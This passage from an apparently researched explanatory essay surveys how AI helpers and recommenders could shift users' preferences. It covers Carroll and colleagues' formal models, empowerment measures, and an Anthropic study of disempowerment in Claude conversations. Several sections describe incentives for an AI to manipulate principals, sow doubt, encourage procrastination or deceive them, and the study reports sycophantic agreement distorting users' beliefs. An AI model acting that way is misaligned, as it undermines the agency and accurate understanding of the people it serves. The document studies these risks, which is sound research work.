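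In the original room, opening the top door scores 1 under one reward and 0 under the other, while handing over the key scores 0.9 under both. Waiting scores 0 under both, so ParetoUD permits either action. It ensures that the principal is no worse off than without the helper, but it does not protect the option that the helper uses up. ParetoUD rejects persuading the principal to want the top door and then opening it, but only because talking has a penalty of 0.1. Without that penalty, a principal who wanted the bottom door would lose nothing compared with inaction, and ParetoUD would permit the plan.

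These examples prove that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system already knows every reward a person could have and how each one arises. A real helper would have to learn all this, but because they assume it is known, their conclusion does not depend on uncertainty about the person.

### How far ahead the system plans

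A longer planning horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because a system trained on ten-step episodes cannot learn a form of persuasion that takes twenty steps. It also gives later rewards more time to outweigh the early losses from influence. Under the real-time notion, converting Bob yields a total reward of 100(n − 1) − 100 over n steps, while doing nothing yields 10n. Doing nothing is better over two steps, by 20 to 0, but converting him is better over three, by 100 to 30. If the system instead plans indefinitely with a discount factor γ, converting him is better whenever γ exceeds 0.55, well below the 0.95 used for the helper in the room.

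The paper proves a general version of this for finite problems with two rewards, where the change from one to the other is permanent. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than without it, maximising real-time reward leads to influence once the horizon is long enough.

No choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people, because shortening the horizon can strengthen the incentive for other kinds of influence. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait gives a recommender more immediate reward than news but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers later rewards. A system that plans one step at a time always shows clickbait to a user who still trusts it, while one that plans further ahead can take the later loss into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

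### Preference shift in recommender systems

Carroll's earlier paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), sets out a way to check how a recommendation policy influences users' preferences. A model learns from users' interaction histories what they prefer and how their preferences change. It then estimates the changes that a policy would cause, and the designer compares them with a set of "safe" changes. The paper proposes using the changes that would occur if users saw random recommendations as the safe set.

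The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. Scores from the learned model correlated with scores based on the true preferences, and training a recommender to keep preference changes close to the safe ones produced policies that scored as safer. This is evidence that a designer can estimate influence without observing people's preferences directly. But it depends on simulated users behaving like real ones and on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices.

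The method also penalises some harmless policies, because no list of safe changes is complete. Suppose a user's interest in football would grow from 20% to 25% with random recommendations and to 60% under a new policy. The method penalises the gap of 35 percentage points whether the policy has hooked the user or introduced them to a sport they will love for years. Random recommendations also affect people, so this baseline differs from having no recommender.

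### Does keeping options open remove the incentive?

A helper rewarded for the principal's options gains nothing by steering them towards wants that are easy to satisfy. Whether it gains from some other kind of influence depends on how the designer measures options. Suppose a principal who holds the key heads for the top door 97% of the time, and the helper could talk them into such doubt that they would try each door half the time. In the simplest version of the room, where the only outcomes are the two doors, the scores are:

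| Measure | Resolute principal | Principal in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate choice | 0.19 bits | 1 bit |
| Effective empowerment | 0.19 bits | 1 bit |
| Discrete choice | 2 doors | 2 doors |
| Potential empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Goal-based power | 0.85 bits | 0.85 bits |

Immediate choice and effective empowerment depend on what the principal actually does, so a helper can raise them by making the principal less settled on a goal. In the opening example, the helper had the opposite incentive, to get the principal to settle on the door that was easiest to open.

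Effective empowerment can rule out one crude strategy, in which the helper tosses a coin, tells the principal which door to use, and the principal obeys. The principal's behaviour looks varied, but the training reward counts only what the principal's action reveals beyond what the state and the helper's action already reveal. If either of these includes the instruction, the principal's obedience adds no information and the helper scores 0. If the helper gave the instruction earlier and the state does not record it, the helper scores 1 bit for dictating the choice.

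The last three measures count what the principal could do, or how well they would pursue each goal on a fixed list. Changing which door they want doesn't directly change these scores, but it can change what they do, which affects later scores. In the room of sixteen squares, a principal with the key can reach all sixteen, but only twelve once they have used it on the top door. A helper that adds up discrete choice over time therefore gains 4 points for each step it persuades them to delay the decision. Potential empowerment and goal-based power also fall once the key has been used on one door, so all three measures can reward a helper for encouraging procrastination.

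Goal-based power also depends on people's beliefs, which affect how well they would pursue each goal. This gives the helper a reason to teach people, but also to deceive them when a false belief would raise their chances of reaching their goals, as in the earlier example of two people who each give way to the other.

Weighting the goals by what the principal seems to want would bring back the original incentive. Suppose the principal can reach the top goal with certainty and the bottom goal half the time, and the goals have weights of 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. The weighted score is 0.6. If the helper persuades the principal to reverse those weights, the score rises to 0.9, although the principal can do nothing new.

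A designer could calculate the scores from the policy the principal would have followed without the helper. This removes the reward for sowing doubt, but like the natural-shifts notion, it requires an estimate of what the person would be like without the helper's influence. The scores also go out of date when the principal changes their mind for good reasons. No helper in the earlier gridworlds or kitchens could change its principal's reward, so those experiments provide no evidence of how strong any of these incentives would be.

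### Teaching, persuasion and manipulation

A ban on all influence would rule out much of what people want from teachers, coaches and friends. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. While tired, Diana scores each nudge at −100 and each step without one at 10. Once energised, she scores each nudge at 100 and each step without one at −100, even for times when she is tired.

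Diana's case has the same rewards and transition probabilities as Bob's. Many people would still protect Bob and nudge Diana, although others would object that the trainer should respect her wish to be left alone. A rule that uses only the rewards and transition probabilities must treat the two cases alike, so it cannot protect Bob and also allow the nudge. ParetoUD forbids both the nudge and the conspiracy theories.

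Any distinction therefore has to use facts that the model leaves out, such as whether the system tells the truth. In the earlier example of the room, somebody has crossed the wires, so each handle opens the opposite door. If the helper explains this, the principal's chance of reaching their goal rises from 0 to, say, 0.95 under either reward. The explanation changes what the principal does but not what they want from the room. If the helper instead invents a danger behind the bottom door, it also changes what the principal does, but leaves someone who wants the bottom door worse off. Telling the truth is not enough, because a helper that describes only the attractions of the top door can steer the principal without saying anything false.

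*Who's in Charge?* adds a test of whether people's judgements and actions still fit their own values. It doesn't count every change in behaviour or lost skill as disempowerment. For example, somebody who forgets how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS can still see their situation accurately and act on what matters to them. People can also follow advice and remain empowered. But an assistant that replaces a person's values with its own may disempower them, even if it means well.

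A person can ask to be persuaded. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then tells it to disregard this and order some. The model cannot directly record her earlier request for resistance, because its rewards score actions and not changes from one reward to another. The paper suggests letting people score those changes too. That would help when Alice's view of the change is stable, but if she welcomes the assistant's firmness in the morning and resents it in the evening, the designer again has to decide which view counts.

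Leaving the last step to the principal does not guarantee their agency either. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that someone who keeps the final choice over whether to use an AI system's work may still lack control over the action the system carries out. The paper examines whether users can revise an earlier direction and keep authority over how the system executes it. A principal who holds the key but knows only what the helper tells them about the doors passes only part of this test.

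### Evidence from conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026 by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, looks for signs of such influence in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. It examines whether a conversation could distort someone's picture of reality, their value judgements or their actions. A language model first filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

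For value judgements, "mild" describes a user who occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion but keeps authority over the answer, and "severe" describes one who systematically hands over moral judgement. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
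| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe potential to disempower the user appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Users generally sought the assistant's involvement, asking who was right in a quarrel or requesting a message to send to a partner, and they seldom pushed back on the answer. Distorted pictures of reality arose most often from the assistant's flattering agreement with what the user already believed, and rarely from outright invention.

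More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human rater's. This is weaker validation than it sounds, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential at above-baseline rates, but this finding comes from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, so it may not represent users in general. The share of conversations in this sample with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the assistant, its users or the kinds of conversation people rated had changed.

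Training on such ratings could reward an assistant for taking over people's decisions, as expected under the final-reward notion. The researchers checked this with a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had a standard preference model choose among them. Giving the model more replies to choose from did not much change how often it chose a disempowering one. It therefore neither favored these replies, as users apparently did, nor selected against them.

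### What transcripts cannot show

Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between what a person wants and what they would have wanted without the system. A transcript doesn't show what the user would have wanted, and it rarely shows what they valued beforehand, so *Who's in Charge?* mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. It found signs that users had acted on a distorted picture of reality in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values in 0.018%. These rates are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to the conversation to say so.

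The study also defines disempowerment by what happens to a person in a situation, whereas agency is a lasting capacity. Someone who sends a scripted apology today may write their own tomorrow, or may gradually lose the confidence to do so. A single conversation would look the same in either case. Distinguishing the two would require following people over time, ideally after randomly assigning some of them an assistant, and later comparing what both groups can decide and do without one. The researchers recommend interviews, analysis across many sessions and randomised trials.

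*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), a later ethnographic study of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, gives a more favourable picture of how people use assistants. Participants consistently linked their continued use to gains in their own agency, and these perceived gains often outweighed concerns about accuracy. This helps explain why people keep using assistants, but people can still feel they have agency after they have lost control.

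Anthropic (2026) also reports a study by Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, based on Claude conversations from April and May. In over half of them, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction while Claude assisted, and people usually adapted what it produced. Most users therefore seem to direct the work within a conversation, but the study did not examine how they came to want what they asked for. Claude classified the conversations, and the researchers could not read them to check its answers.
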